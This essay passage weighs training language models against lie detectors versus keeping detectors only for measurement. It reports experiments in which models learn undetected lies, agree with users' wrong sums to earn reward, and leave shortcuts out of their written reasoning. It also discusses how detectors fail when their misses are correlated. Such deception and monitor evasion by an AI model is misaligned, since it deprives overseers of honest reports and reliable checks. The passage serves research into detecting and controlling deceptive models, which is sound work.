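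Cundy and Gleave, by contrast, recommend training with a lie detector, but only if it catches over 90% of lies on the relevant kind of data, the training involves little exploration, and a strong penalty keeps the model close to an honest starting point. They also recommend keeping other monitors out of training and using them to check whether the model has adapted to the detector it was trained with.

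The best argument for this position is that training without the detector isn't neutral. In their setup, the cheap reviewer prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. Without a detector, every lie is undetected, so training rewards lying. A developer who uses the detector only for measurement will learn that the model lies but will still have to do something about it.

Supporters of measurement can reply that the developer should then fix whatever rewarded the lies. Developers can try this without a detector. In an experiment from *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a small Qwen model earned points for agreeing with users' wrong sums, but each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers later described the evaluator as impossible to sway, the model accepted 22% of wrong sums on average, compared with 48% after the same training without the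 descriptions. The method worked in only six of nine runs, so it isn't yet a dependable alternative.

The case against training on written reasoning looks stronger than the case against ever training on internal probes. A model can often leave a shortcut out of its reasoning and still take it, and both OpenAI and Google saw reasoning become less informative under training pressure. The results of training on probes depended on the conditions, and some of the trained models were mostly honest. But a developer can confirm that a probe catches over 90% of lies only by testing it on labeled lies of the kind the new training might produce, and these are hardest to get where the developer most needs a detector.

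Holding detectors back helps only if they make different mistakes. If two detectors each miss 10% of lies, the second catches 90% of the lies that get past the first when their mistakes are unrelated, but none when they miss the same lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a fresh probe on the activations of models that had already been through this training, and the rate of undetected lies hardly changed. A second probe of the same design may therefore be a poor check. Something like the honest persona might be better, since a developer can add it after the main training, but Dietz and colleagues didn't test it on a model trained against a detector.

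A held-back detector also loses some of its independence each time a developer acts on its results. A developer who discards every model that fails the check and trains another will eventually get one that passes, perhaps only because the detector misses its kind of lies. Choosing among ten finished models selects for undetected lies much less strongly than thousands of training steps against the detector would, but the developer still needs to count the attempts, because a pass on the tenth is weaker evidence of honesty than a pass on the first.
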